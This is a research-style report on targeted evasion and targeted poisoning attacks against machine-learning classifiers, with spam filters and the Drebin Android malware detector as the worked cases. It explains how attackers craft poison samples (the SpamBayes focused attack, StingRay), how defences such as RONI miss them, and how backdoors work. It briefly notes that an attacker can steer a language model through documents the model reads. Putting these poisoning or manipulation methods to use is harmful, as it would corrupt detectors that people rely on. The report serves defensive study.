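# Targeted Evasion and Targeted Poisoning: How Control of the Target or of the Training Data Decides Which Attack Is Possible

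## What each attack is and what the attacker must control

Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples to sort items into categories. Spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition gates all depend on them, and in each case someone can gain from a wrong answer. The study of attacks on classifiers is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the message readable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that wrote detection rules for computer worms.

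The spammer altered the item that the filter had to label, while the worm attack altered the data from which the software learned. When an attacker cares about one particular item (a file, an email, an image or a prompt), that item is called the target sample, and the two approaches are called targeted evasion and targeted poisoning. An attacker can rarely choose freely between them, because evasion requires access to the target sample and poisoning requires access to the training data.

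### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier assigns an item one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malicious". It does this using features, which are numbers that describe the item. A simple example is Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones described in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017). Drebin scans an app's files for eight kinds of strings, including the permissions the app requests, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. Each known string is a feature, with a value of 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. Drebin multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and flags the app as malware if the total is zero or more.

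A developer sets those weights by assembling a training set, a collection of labeled items, and running a learning algorithm that finds weights to fit the labels. The labels come from a label source. Human reviewers label photographs, and an antivirus service such as VirusTotal often labels malware. If S is the training set and A is the learning algorithm, the finished classifier is h = A(S), and h(x) is the label it gives to item x.

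Each possible item corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. Test time is the period after training, when the classifier labels items it did not train on. A detector makes a false positive error when it flags a harmless item as harmful, and a false negative error when it passes a harmful item as harmless.

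Developers keep retraining most security classifiers on fresh data because spam and malware change. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains its spam filter periodically, for instance every week, on all the email its users have received. Anyone who can email those users can then add a sample to the next training set, so each retraining gives outsiders another chance to shift the filter's decision boundary.

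### The two attacks defined

Let t be the target sample and y_d the wrong label that the attacker desires for it.

In **targeted evasion**, the attacker leaves the classifier h unchanged and looks for an allowed modification t′ of the target such that h(t′) = y_d.

In **targeted poisoning**, the target t is unchanged. The attacker chooses a set P of poison samples, training items that the attacker has made or altered, so that the classifier h = A(S ∪ P) gives h(t) = y_d.

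In evasion, the attacker can make only allowed changes to the input. Changes to a malware file must leave its working code intact, because a file that no longer does damage is useless to its author. Biggio and Roli give the example of adding instructions that the program never executes, so some feature values can increase but not decrease. For images, they describe a cap on the total change and a lower and upper limit for each pixel. Setting both limits to a pixel's current value keeps it unchanged.

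An attacker who does not control the target cannot change its features, so both limits equal the present value for every feature. The only allowed version of t is then t itself, and evasion succeeds only if h(t) = y_d, meaning that the classifier was already wrong. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. Similarly, poisoning has no effect if the attacker has no way into the training data, because P is empty and the victim trains the same classifier as before.

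Finding good poison samples is computationally harder than finding an evasive change to the target. An evasion attacker who knows the model can calculate which small changes move the target fastest towards the boundary, which stays fixed. A poisoner has to predict how the poison will affect an entire training run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes this as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the model weights that best fit the clean and poison images together. The outer problem is to choose poison images so that a model with those weights mislabels the unmodified target. An exact solution would require a full training run for every small adjustment to the poison.

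Huang and colleagues therefore look only two training steps ahead. They also average over 24 of their own models at different stages of training, because the attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim will feed in the data. Crafting 500 poison images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, took about six hours on one graphics processor. A determined attacker could easily manage that, but would also need a good idea of the victim's data.

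Models like those 24 are surrogate models, the attacker's own imitations of the victim's classifier, used to prepare and test an attack. Evasion attackers use them too. In both cases, success depends on whether what works on the surrogate also works on the real system.

Evasion manipulates an input at test time and leaves the model intact, so it changes only the label of the altered item. Poisoning takes effect only once the victim trains on the poison, which produces a different model. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, attributes the long-lasting effects of poisoning to this difference in timing. The different model may make new mistakes on items in which the attacker has no interest, and these are called collateral damage. Suciu and colleagues measure collateral damage by dividing the performance of the poisoned classifier by that of the clean one, so 1 means no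 loss. They count keeping the damage low among the attacker's goals, because a visible drop in accuracy raises suspicion.

Two further measures recur in the literature. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poison. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the target gets the label the attacker wanted. Huang and colleagues apply it strictly, so if the attacker wants a bird labelled "dog" and the model answers "frog", the attempt counts as a failure.

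### A worked example

A hypothetical malware detector uses a single feature, a suspicion score. Its training set contains three benign files with scores 1, 2 and 3 and three malicious files with scores 7, 8 and 9. The learning algorithm computes the mean of each class, 2 and 8, and puts a threshold halfway between them, at 5. The detector blocks every file that scores above the threshold.

A malware author has a file that scores 6, above the detector's threshold of 5, so the detector blocks it. The author removes a suspicious-looking permission the malware doesn't need, the score falls to 4.9, and the file passes. The threshold hasn't changed, and every other file gets the same label as before.

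Suppose a software firm's rival wants the detector to block the firm's benign app, which scores 4. The rival cannot edit the app but can add files that score 4 to the training set with the label "malicious". The first such file lowers the malicious mean from 8 to 7 and the threshold from 5 to 4.5. The second lowers the threshold to 4.2, and the third lowers it to exactly 4. The fourth brings the mean of the seven files labelled malicious to about 5.71 and the threshold to about 3.86, so the detector blocks the unchanged app.

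The rival's attack also affects uninvolved developers. A harmless file with a score of 4.5 used to pass, but the detector now blocks it, along with everything else between 3.86 and 5. This is unavoidable with one feature and one threshold. A classifier with many features can avoid it, because its boundary can bend around a single point without changing how nearby points are classified. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained on slightly altered images labels an unaltered photograph of a parrot as a dog, but still labels an eagle, an owl and a lovebird correctly.

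The rival's success also depends on how the files are labelled. If the label source inspects the rival's four files, finds nothing wrong and labels them benign, the benign mean rises to about 3.14 and the threshold to about 5.57, which leaves the app further from being flagged as malicious. To succeed without controlling the labels, the rival needs files that score like the app but that the label source will still label malicious, such as real malware modified to resemble the app. In this kind of poisoning, called clean-label, the attacker does not choose the labels, and each poison sample looks correctly labelled to whoever labels it.

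More extreme poison would lower the threshold faster. Two files with a score of 1 and the label "malicious" would bring it down to 3.6. But a score of 1 is typical of harmless software, so a competent label source is unlikely to label such files malicious. The band of wrongly blocked files would also be wider.

Four poison samples in a training set of ten make a poisoning rate of 40%. A larger training set would not help the rival, because if the classes keep their means of 2 and 8, the rival always needs more files at 4 than there are genuine malicious files. This requirement comes from using averages, which weight every point equally, and does not hold for poisoning in general.

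Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) worked out a similar attack in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and derived a lower bound on the attacker's effort. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and treats anything outside as an anomaly. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point G outside the sphere. The detector retrains only on points it has accepted, so the attacker cannot submit copies of G. Instead, the attacker places points at the edge of the sphere on the side facing G, waits for retraining to shift the centre, and repeats this at the new edge.

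If the detector begins with N genuine points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. For N = 100, that is 172 points for one radius and 639 for two. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and that the detector receives no new genuine data during the attack. In practice, new genuine data would keep pulling the centre back.

### Which attack each kind of control allows

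Whether the attacker controls the target and whether the attacker can influence the training data are separate matters, so there are four possible situations.

| | No influence on training | Influence on training |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the target** | Targeted evasion | Targeted evasion, targeted poisoning, a mixture of the two, or a backdoor |
| **Does not control the target** | Neither attack | Targeted poisoning only |

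The malware author in the example is at the top left, and the rival is at the bottom right. An attacker at the bottom left can neither edit the item nor reach the training data, and has to look for another route, such as a document that a language model will read at run time.

An attacker in the top right, with control of both the target and the training data, has the easiest task because a little of each kind of control can replace a lot of either. Suppose the malware author cannot lower the file's score below 5.4 without breaking it. Evasion alone fails against a threshold of 5. Adding one poison sample with a score of 6 and the label "benign" raises the benign mean to 3 and the threshold to 5.5, so the file passes with its score of 5.4.

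Backdoors, which belong in the same cell, are a form of poisoning that teaches the model to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. If the detector has a second feature, the presence of some rare string, the attacker can fill the training set with files that contain the string and are labelled "benign". A suitable learning algorithm will then treat the string as strong evidence that a file is harmless. The malware author can get a file with any score past the detector by adding the string, while the detector treats files without it much as before. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, which alters only training data, because a backdoor also requires the trigger in the samples that the model is meant to get wrong. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training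 and testing data.

An ordinary backdoor is therefore useless to the rival, who would have to insert the trigger into somebody else's app. The exception is when the app already contains a distinctive string, such as the developer's name. The rival can then poison the training data against that string without inserting anything into the app. Although this resembles a backdoor, it is targeted poisoning because the attacker doesn't change the target.

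In practice, control comes in degrees, though the table shows it only as yes or no. Suciu and colleagues use "leverage" to mean the subset of features that an attacker can modify. A malware author may be able to add permissions but not change the file's reputation score. Features the attacker cannot modify can cancel the effect of the modified ones.

Control is also different from knowledge. The rival cannot change the app but must be able to read it to know that the poison belongs at a score of 4. Suciu and colleagues give their poisoner read-only access to the target's features. Cinà and colleagues found that some poisoning attacks depend crucially on knowledge of the test samples, which earlier papers had not stated as a requirement. They also do not expect poison designed for one item to work on another, even of the same class. A rival who wants to block next year's version of the app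 therefore has to guess what it will look like.

For some newer systems, "training data" must include labelled examples supplied with a query. Tabular foundation models are pretrained models that receive a small table of such examples with each query and need no retraining of their weights. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same division to them. A context-time attacker tampers with the labelled examples, while a test-time attacker changes only the row to be labelled. The two columns of the table above still apply because the division depends on access to the examples the model bases its answers on.

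### Two meanings of "targeted"

In this report, "targeted" evasion or poisoning means that the attacker has picked one sample and wants the model to get it wrong. Many papers on images instead use "targeted" to mean that the attacker has picked which wrong label the model should give.

An attack can target a specific item without targeting a specific label, or a label without an item. For example, an attacker may want a detector to misread one particular stop sign as anything else, or may want any picture at all to be classified as "speed limit". With only two labels the distinction disappears, because a benign app can be misclassified only as malicious, so it mattered little in early research on spam and malware.

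*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced a separate term, error specificity, for classifiers with more than two classes. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and error-generic if any wrong label will do. Biggio and Roli adopt the term and explain in a footnote that they reject the other use of "targeted" because it invites confusion with the older meaning. NIST's report still uses both meanings. In its discussion of evasion, "targeted" means that the attacker selects the class, while in its discussion of poisoning it means that the attack concerns a small number of chosen samples.

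Papers differ on whether a backdoor counts as a targeted attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lists the two separately. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a specialised subset of targeted poisoning, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the backdoor as its example of what "targeted" means. Grouping them is partly reasonable, since a backdoor aims at a specific result and leaves general accuracy alone. But it hides the requirement that matters most for working out who could carry out the attack, which is that the attacker must be able to add a trigger to the input. A high success rate for a backdoor is therefore no evidence that a rival could get an app blocked without modifying it.

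### From the 2006 taxonomy to NIST's list of capabilities

The distinction between the two attacks goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which classifies attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training by influencing the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and use methods such as probing the finished system. The second, specificity, is a continuous scale from targeted attacks, which focus on one point or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which have a looser goal such as causing any false negative. The third is the kind of harm. An integrity attack lets intrusions through, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

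The rival's attack is causative and targeted, but it is hard to place on the axis of harm because blocking one app does not make a detector unusable. Nelson and colleagues later gave simpler definitions, in which integrity violations produce false negatives and availability violations produce false positives. Under these definitions, blocking a single harmless item is a causative targeted availability attack.

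The axis of influence had a larger gap. It records whether the attacker can affect training but does not separately record whether the attacker can alter the target. Later definitions added this, though not always in the same way. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines causative attacks as those that may affect either training data alone or both training and testing data, and exploratory attacks as those that affect only testing data. Biggio and Roli call an attack causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data. Taken literally, their wording does not cover the rival, who can manipulate only the training data.

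NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach. It cites the framework of Cinà and colleagues as the inspiration for its classification of poisoning attacks. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists six attacker capabilities and the attacks that rely on them.

| Capability | What it means for the attacker | Where it matters |
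|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Can insert or modify some training samples | Targeted poisoning, backdoors, other data poisoning |
| Testing data control | Can alter the items that the deployed model labels | Evasion, backdoors |
| Label limit | Cannot set the labels of the poison samples | Clean-label poisoning |
| Model control | Can change the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | Can change the learning code or the libraries it uses | Some backdoors |
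| Query access | Can submit items and see the model's answers | Evasion without inside knowledge, most privacy attacks |

Listing training data control and testing data control separately gives the four cells of the earlier table. The rival has training data control but no testing data control, and usually has a label limit, meaning it cannot control the labels. The label limit is a restriction rather than a capability, but it is listed because it changes which poison will work, as the rival's four files showed when the label source labeled them benign. NIST remarks that targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, since inserting several samples with the wrong label is enough. Most research on targeted poisoning therefore assumes that the attacker does not control them.

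An attacker who controls the model or the source code can attack without altering the training data. If a firm outsources all of its model training, the contractor can plant a backdoor without poisoning any dataset the firm can inspect. Cinà and colleagues point out that the contractor must still return a model that passes the firm's accuracy checks, which rules out indiscriminate damage but still allows a narrow backdoor.

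For generative systems, such as chatbots, NIST gives a shorter list: training data control, query access, resource control and model control. The list no longer uses the term "testing data control". Attackers with query access write their own prompts. Attackers with resource control alter documents or web pages that the model processes while answering another user. Neither capability lets an attacker rewrite another user's question.

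## A rival's email and the spam filter

A contractor bidding for a job would gain if the customer never saw the competing bids. The contractor cannot edit those bids, because other firms write and send them, but can email the customer, whose spam filter may learn from the mail it receives. Targeted poisoning is therefore the only option, as it is for the developer who wants a competitor's app blocked. Nelson and colleagues proposed this scenario in 2008 and were among the first to test such an attack on a real system. They attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

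### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the token appears mainly in spam. A score near 0 means that it appears mainly in legitimate email, which spam researchers call ham. For a word w, the raw score is

P(w) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain w, and b is the share of the ham emails that do.

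A word that has appeared in only one email would get a raw score of exactly 0 or 1, which is too confident. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior value x:

f(w) = (s x + N(w) P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s is the strength of the prior. If s is 1, the prior counts as much as one email.

SpamBayes labels a new message using up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using Fisher's method, a standard way of merging independent statistical tests, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring 0.15 or less is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Some email programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on a legitimate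 email nearly as bad as a spam label.

### The focused attack

In the focused attack described by Nelson and colleagues, the contractor first guesses which words the competing bid will contain. The names of the rival companies, their products and their employees are good guesses, and bids that follow a common template are even easier to predict. The contractor then sends the customer spam containing those words. When the filter next retrains, it counts these emails as spam and raises the spam scores of the words in them. The competing bid later arrives unaltered and gets a higher spam score than it would have before the retraining.

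This is a clean-label attack, meaning the contractor does not need to control the labels. The attack emails really are spam, so a person who labels them correctly helps the attack. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. If the customer retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the contractor must also write attack emails that the current filter gets wrong.

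Suppose the training set has 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam emails, and a word from the bid appears in 50 of the ham emails and none of the spam. With a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 1, its score is 0.5/51, or about 0.01. The contractor now sends 300 spam emails containing the word. The word is now in 300 of 2,800 spam emails, or 10.7%, and still in 50 of 2,500 ham emails, or 2%, so the raw score is

10.7 / (10.7 + 2) ≈ 0.84

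The prior barely changes this, because the word now appears in 350 emails. The word was strong evidence of ham and is now fairly strong evidence of spam.

Unusual words take far fewer emails to attack. A product name that is not in the training data has a score of 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores it. One attack email raises the score to 0.75, and 300 raise it to 0.998.

The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words the contractor guesses. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. For two words, H = p(1 − ln p), where p is the product of their scores, and S comes from the same formula with each score f replaced by 1 − f. A bid with just two words, both scoring 0.01 before the attack, has a message score below 0.001, which is clearly ham. If the contractor guesses one word and raises its score to 0.84, the message score becomes 0.30, which is unsure. If the contractor guesses both and raises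 each to 0.84, the message score becomes 0.92, which is spam.

Wrong guesses do not weaken the attack. Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows the whole bid therefore cannot do better than including all its words. If the attacker knows nothing about the bid, they can include an entire dictionary, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack.

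Dictionary attacks are indiscriminate. In one test, the attack emails contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The contractor is better off with a filter that still seems to work, because an attack like this may persuade the customer to turn the filter off, which would let the competing bids through.

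### How well the attack worked

For each test of the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues built a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The messages came from a public research collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of a target email with a fixed probability.

With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, 60% of the targets changed class, to either unsure or spam. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack can work with so few correct guesses because the spam scores of guessed words rise a lot, while those of missed words fall only slightly. In the example above, the score of a word that appears in 50 ham and 50 spam emails would fall from 0.50 to 0.47 after 300 attack emails that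 do not contain it.

Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 of 5,000 is 6%, and 16% would be 800. Either number is a lot of mail to send to one customer, but it would be less conspicuous if, as they assume, an organisation trains a single filter on everyone's mail.

A later experiment by members of the same team needed far fewer attack emails. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which 1%, or roughly ten, were attack emails. When the attacker guessed half of a target's words, the filter still classified only 5.8% of targets as ham. The smaller inboxes probably helped the attack, since more of a target's words would have been rare or new to the filter. The 32% in the earlier paper may also leave out targets that the filter classified as unsure.

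### Why RONI misses the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding an email to the training set, the defender trains two small filters, one with the email and one without it. Both filters then label a quiz set of messages whose correct labels the defender knows. If the filter trained with the email does noticeably worse, the defender rejects the email.

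Each test set in the 2008 experiments had 50 messages. Every dictionary email caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer ham messages on average, while ordinary spam never caused a drop of more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two numbers caught all dictionary emails and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

A dictionary email is easy to catch because it raises the spam score of almost every common word, and the ham in any quiz set is full of those words. A focused attack email raises the scores of words in one particular bid. The quiz messages contain few of those words, so a filter trained with the email performs almost as well as one trained without it, and RONI accepts the email. The defender cannot add the bid to the quiz set because it has not arrived yet, although Suciu and colleagues later tested a version of RONI that is given the target.

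Barreno and colleagues tested a refined version of RONI with quizzes of 100 messages. It rejected every dictionary email, but only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The detection rate rises with the attacker's knowledge because an email containing more of the target's words overlaps more with other mail. The table below gives the outcome for 35 targets.

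| Share of words guessed | Ham / unsure / spam without RONI | Ham / unsure / spam with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% / 65% / 5.2% | 36% / 59% / 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% / 71% / 23% | 19% / 61% / 20% |
| 90% | 0% / 21% / 79% | 20% / 19% / 62% |
| 100% | 0% / 14% / 86% | 21% / 13% / 66% |

RONI rescues about a fifth of the targets when the attacker knows the bid well, and most of the rest still go to spam. Even without an attack, RONI rejected about 3% of genuine training emails, and the share of ham the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%, although it did better on spam. Training also took about a hundred times as long.

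### The spammer can edit the message

An ordinary spammer wants the opposite result, a false negative, and writes the message that the filter classifies. The simplest approach is to add words that the filter associates with legitimate email. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this on two kinds of filter, which they trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was naive Bayes, which scores words separately, much as SpamBayes does. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its word weights together to fit the labels.

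Spammers had been padding their messages with random dictionary words for some time, and the filters had learned to associate those words with spam, so adding them made spam look more like spam. The focused attack relies on the same effect.

Choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Without sending the filter any test messages, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes by adding 112 words, and past maximum entropy by adding 149.

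An attacker who can send test messages and see the results needs to add fewer words to get spam through. Lowd and Meek start with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and change the first into the second a word at a time until the label flips, which leaves a message that the filter only just labels as spam. They then add dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. A more thorough search that ranks the words by strength cut the number needed to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but took more than 60,000 test messages.

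None of this helps the contractor, who could add such words only to their own emails. The only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter frequently, with extra weight on the newest messages. In their preliminary test, this restored both filters to roughly their original performance, because words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as signs of legitimate email. But each retraining also gives the contractor a chance to poison the filter, and the extra weight on new messages would increase the effect of each attack email.

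Spammers can use poisoning too, if the filter trains on messages it classifies as legitimate. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a planned advertisement that reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two look identical to a filter that only considers individual words, so if it learns that the first is legitimate, the advertisement will look legitimate too. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues later demonstrated an attack on SpamBayes that gets spam into the inbox, in *Misleading learners* (2009).

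### Whether large email providers are still exposed

Nobody appears to have published a test of the focused attack against a large email provider's live filter, such as Gmail's or Outlook's. Indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the attack would be harder there than against SpamBayes, but not impossible.

Outsiders can still influence what these filters learn. A Google spokesperson said in August 2025 that Gmail's filters consider whether people mark an email as spam, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters*. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, announced a Google language model that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Google has not disclosed how much of that spam it trains on. Google's help page *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages*, online in April 2026, lists "words that look like spam"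 and a sender's history of spamming as reasons for blocking an email.

Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) describes at least four large attempts by spammers, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google's feedback systems to take out a competitor. On its research site, Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky rates poisoning as far more dangerous to its own anti-spam model than altered inputs, partly because attackers cannot interact with the model directly.

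Several defences that Bursztein recommends would hinder the contractor. A provider can limit how many training examples each user contributes, so 300 emails to one customer would have little effect. Gmail combines a linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and a reputation system, and poisoned word scores might mislead only one of them. Bursztein also advises testing each new model on a fixed set of known messages before launch, but this has the same weakness as RONI, because the set cannot include a bid that nobody has sent yet.

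The words in an email matter less when a filter also considers the sender's reputation. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed the head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, who said that SURBL ignores content and looks at whether a sender's mail reaches spamtraps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited email. The contractor's spam would damage the contractor's own reputation, and email from a competitor with a good record might still reach the inbox.

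Even so, a large provider's model can block legitimate mail because it looks like spam. For two days in April 2025, Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, flagged genuine emails from the software company Adobe. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reported that Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model that had reacted to "their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Emails containing Adobe web links were particularly affected. There is no sign that anyone caused this error on purpose, but a focused attacker would want to produce the same one.

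Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest modern test, on text messages, in *SpamDam*. They trained filters on spam that people had reported on social media, then simulated false reports meant to make the filters block an organisation's harmless messages. They call this a "reverse backdoor", but it is targeted poisoning if the organisation already uses the pattern that the attacker teaches the filter to block. Poisoning 1% of the spam messages gave an attack success rate of up to 54.12% and changed overall accuracy by only 1.58%. The researchers tested their own filters, which lacked the limits on individual users and the reputation checks that protect Gmail.

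## A competitor's app and the Android malware detector

A rival who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app has to use poisoning, like the contractor with the spam filter. Suciu and colleagues built a poisoning attack called StingRay for attackers in this position and tested it on the Android detector Drebin, among other systems. In all their Drebin experiments, however, they tried to get malware past the detector. Blocking a harmless app differs from this in ways that matter to the rival.

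### What the rival can reach

The rival can download the competitor's app, unpack it, add suspicious permissions and build a new version, which a detector may well flag. But Android apps carry their developer's digital signature, which the rival cannot forge. The altered version is therefore a separate app, and flagging it does not affect the original that customers install. To use evasion against the original, the rival would need access to the competitor's release process.

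To poison the detector, the rival needs to know the target's features, which is easy if the detector computes them from the app file, because anyone can download it. The rival also needs a way to get files into the training set. Detector developers collect apps from app stores and from services such as VirusTotal, which accept files from the public.

The last requirement, a set of poison samples that will be labeled "malicious", is the hardest to meet because Suciu and colleagues assume that the attack must be clean-label. They also assume that the label source and the clean detector both classify the target correctly, so exact copies of the competitor's app would not help the rival.

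### How Drebin learns

To build the detector, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (*DREBIN*, 2014) gathered apps between August 2010 and October 2012, mostly from the Google Play store, with others from Chinese and Russian markets, websites and malware forums. They sent every app to VirusTotal and labelled it malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. After removing adware, they had 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Suciu and colleagues give 123,453 as the total, but their full training set of 85,148 apps is 66% of the two groups combined, so they probably used both.

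Four of Drebin's eight kinds of feature come from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its permissions, hardware needs, components and the system events it responds to. The other four come from the app's code. The whole collection contained about 545,000 different features, but each app has only a tiny fraction of them.

Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which sets weights to separate the two classes with the widest possible gap. People can read the weights directly. The FakeInstaller family of malware, for example, hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. The feature that contributed most to its detection was a call for sending text messages, with a weight of 1.12. On apps outside the training set, Drebin detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign apps.

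Researchers still use Drebin widely. *DRMD* (2025) calls Drebin's classifier a "foundational benchmark", and *More Is Never Less* (2026) applies Drebin's feature extractor to 224,965 Google Play apps. But Drebin is a research system with published features, and a commercial detector may use features that its maker keeps secret.

### How StingRay makes poison

StingRay needs a target and a wanted label, which in the Drebin experiments are a malicious app and "benign". It works as follows:

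1. Train a surrogate model on whatever training data the attacker has.
2. Choose a base app that already has the wanted label and is similar to the target.
3. Copy a few of the target's features into the base app. For Drebin, the number was ten.
4. Estimate how much harm this one sample would do to the surrogate, and discard it if the harm exceeds a limit.
5. Otherwise, add the sample to the surrogate's training set and retrain. If the surrogate still labels the target correctly, return to step 2.

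The loop ends when the surrogate mislabels the target or the attacker runs out of samples. The attacker also sets a minimum number of samples, in case the victim filters some out. Before releasing any, the attacker compares the overall performance of the poisoned and clean surrogates. If performance has dropped too far, or the poisoned surrogate still labels the target correctly, the attacker calls off the attack.

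Starting from an app that already has the wanted label solves most of the labelling problem. A harmless app that requests permission to edit contacts but never uses it is still harmless, so the label source will probably still label it benign. The attacker copies only a few of the target's features into each poison sample but varies which ones, so that together the samples teach the detector to associate the whole set with benign apps.

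Suppose the target has 40 features and a total score of 2, and Drebin flags any app that scores zero or more. The attacker adds 80 poison samples with ten of these features each, so each feature appears in an average of 20 samples. Each sample has little effect alone, but if retraining on all of them lowers the features' weights by an average of 0.06, the target's score falls by 2.4 to −0.4, and Drebin no longer flags the malware.

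Copying more features into each sample would reduce the number of samples needed. But the samples would then look more like malware, and the label source might label them malware. They might also look odd beside other benign apps.

### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues argue that earlier papers described attackers too loosely. Researchers often call an attack "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside the model, but one such paper lets its attacker know every feature, while another gives the attacker only the raw files. Most tests of whether an attack transfers from a surrogate to the real system varied only the learning algorithm. Security companies are more likely to hide their features. The FAIL model therefore describes an attacker along four dimensions:

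- **Features:** which of the features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its settings.
- **Instances:** which labelled training items the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify.

Leverage in evasion is the ability to change the target's features, while in poisoning it is the ability to change the features of the poison samples. The rival can therefore have plenty of leverage without being able to change anything in the competitor's app.

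An attacker targeting Drebin would start out knowing a good deal about it, because Arp and colleagues offered their malware samples and all the extracted features to other researchers. A commercial detector might use a well-known algorithm with private training data, and mix features anyone can extract with secret ones, such as a file's reputation score.

### Results on Drebin

Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 attacks on their own reimplementation of Drebin. Each attack targeted a different malicious app and could use up to 425 poison samples, or 0.5% of the training set. The researchers mixed the poison samples with the clean apps and trained the detector from scratch.

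An attacker with full knowledge succeeded half the time. Successful attacks used 77 poison samples on average, less than 0.1% of the training set, and the detector kept 99% of its performance. Most failed attacks reached the cap of 425 poison samples. Suciu and colleagues suggest that some targets may lie too far from the decision boundary, but they could not explain what makes a target hard to attack.

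They then weakened the attacker in ten ways. The table shows how often an attack appeared to succeed on the attacker's surrogate and how often it also succeeded on the real detector.

| Attacker's limitation | Success on surrogate | Success on detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
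| Does not know the SVM's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Has 8,514 similar apps but no training apps | 53% | 21% |
| Has 43,865 similar apps but no training apps | 36% | 29% |
| Can modify only manifest features | 32% | 32% |
| Same, with 10% of the training apps | 49% | 16% |
| Same, with 1% of the training apps | 73% | 12% |

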